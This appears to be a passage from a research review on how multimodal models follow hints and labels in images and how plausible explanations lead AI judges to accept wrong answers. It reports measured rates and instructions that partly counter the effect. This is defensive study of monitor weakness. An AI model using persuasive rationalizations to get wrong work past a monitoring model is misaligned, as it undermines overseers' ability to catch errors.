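The answer alone helped more than the full trace, and the trace barely helped without the answer. The model adopted whatever answer it received, even a wrong one. A restored trace can therefore correct the model by revealing the right answer, which may partly explain the 79.2%. The edited traces contained mostly generic advice about how to approach the question, so this result doesn't show that visual reasoning is useless.

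Editing a trace can also show which parts affect the answer. Some models insert images into their traces. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) reports that corrupting these images barely changed the answers, while altering the trace's text changed them significantly. None of these replacement tests used a written label in the picture.

### Is open reliance on a label a mistake?

Relying on a label can be reasonable. If the photograph showed a closed box marked "clock", the label would be the best evidence of what was inside. A model that wrote "I can't see the contents, so I am going by the label" would be reasoning well, even if the label was wrong.

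How much a label should count depends on how often such labels are right and how clear the picture is. Suppose an object is either a clock or a taxi, its label reads "taxi", and labels of this kind are right nine times out of ten. The label then favors "taxi" by nine to one. A model should answer "taxi" if the picture favors "clock" by only two to one, but "clock" if the picture favors "clock" by 50 to one. When the clock is in plain view, "the label says taxi, so taxi" is a reasoning error, even if the model states this reasoning openly.

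A model that weighs labels sensibly should also take their source into account. In one of Rahimiakbar and colleagues' tests, the hint came from an earlier annotator and included a warning that it might be wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still chose the suggested wrong color in 43 of 49 scenes, the same number as with the ordinary hint. It had named all 49 colors correctly without a hint, so it had little reason to follow one. The warning did make the model mention the hint much more often, and the number of errors in which it didn't mention the hint fell from 39 to five.

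The results of Islam and colleagues also don't look like a careful weighing of testimony, which would normally give an expert's word more weight than an unsupported statement. When the claim came with the question, 56.9% of traces yielded to the bare statement "The answer is …", compared with 44.3% for a claim from a self-described expert and 24.6% for a user who was "absolutely convinced". A model may treat the bare statement as part of the question, which it is supposed to accept, but treat the convinced user's claim as one person's opinion.

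That suggests a different defense of open reliance, that the model believes it has been told to use the cue. The model gave this reason when it followed a hint it had called spatially impossible. It had misread an opinion as an instruction, but its conclusion follows from that misreading. To avoid the error, it would have to learn that a suggestion, or a note in a photograph, is not an order. Training it to look more carefully at the picture wouldn't help.

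### Plausible explanations mislead other models

Developers often use one model to check another's answers, and a rationalization can mislead the checker too. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a picture, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They then repeated the test with an explanation supporting the answer. When the answer was wrong, the explanation argued for something the picture contradicted, which amounts to a prompt-text conflict. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones.

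Without explanations, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. With a short justification they rejected 29.7%, and with a reasoning trace 28.6%. Arguments written with 41 deliberate persuasion techniques were no more persuasive than the short justifications (29.9% rejected). A judge accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" once they came with a plausible explanation, but only 10% when the explanation was empty and generic.

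The judges also became less likely to reject right answers by mistake. That rate fell from 23.3% to 11.7% with reasoning traces. Cai and colleagues separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong, *d*′, from its general strictness, *c*. If *w* is the share of wrong answers it rejects and *r* the share of right answers it rejects, then:

- *d*′ = *z*(*w*) − *z*(*r*)
- *c* = ½ [*z*(*w*) + *z*(*r*)]

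Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. At the average rates above, reasoning traces lower *c* from −0.46 to −0.88, while *d*′ changes only from 0.54 to 0.63. The judges mostly became more lenient, and their ability to tell right from wrong did not clearly change. Overall accuracy therefore fell by less than two points, which understates the loss for anyone who mainly needs to catch errors.

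An explanation had to fit the answer to persuade the judges. When Cai and colleagues attached a trace from a different question, all 14 judges became stricter. Knowing the right answer only partly protected judges from persuasion. On a separate set of easy questions, they answered 93.2% correctly on average when working alone, but persuasive explanations still lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. On the main set, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were the two exceptions, rejecting more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

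The judges used by Islam and colleagues were less exposed to this problem because they received the correct answer and the model's original trace along with the trace they had to assess. A model monitoring traces in everyday use doesn't have the correct answer. Cai and colleagues tried to make 10 of the models more careful judges, and two instructions worked best. Telling the judge to decide conservatively raised the average rejection of wrong answers by 25% relative to explanations alone, and telling it to answer the question itself first raised it by 13%. The effect varied widely between models, with the conservative instruction raising Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate by 22.7 points but lowering InternVL3.5-8B's by one point.
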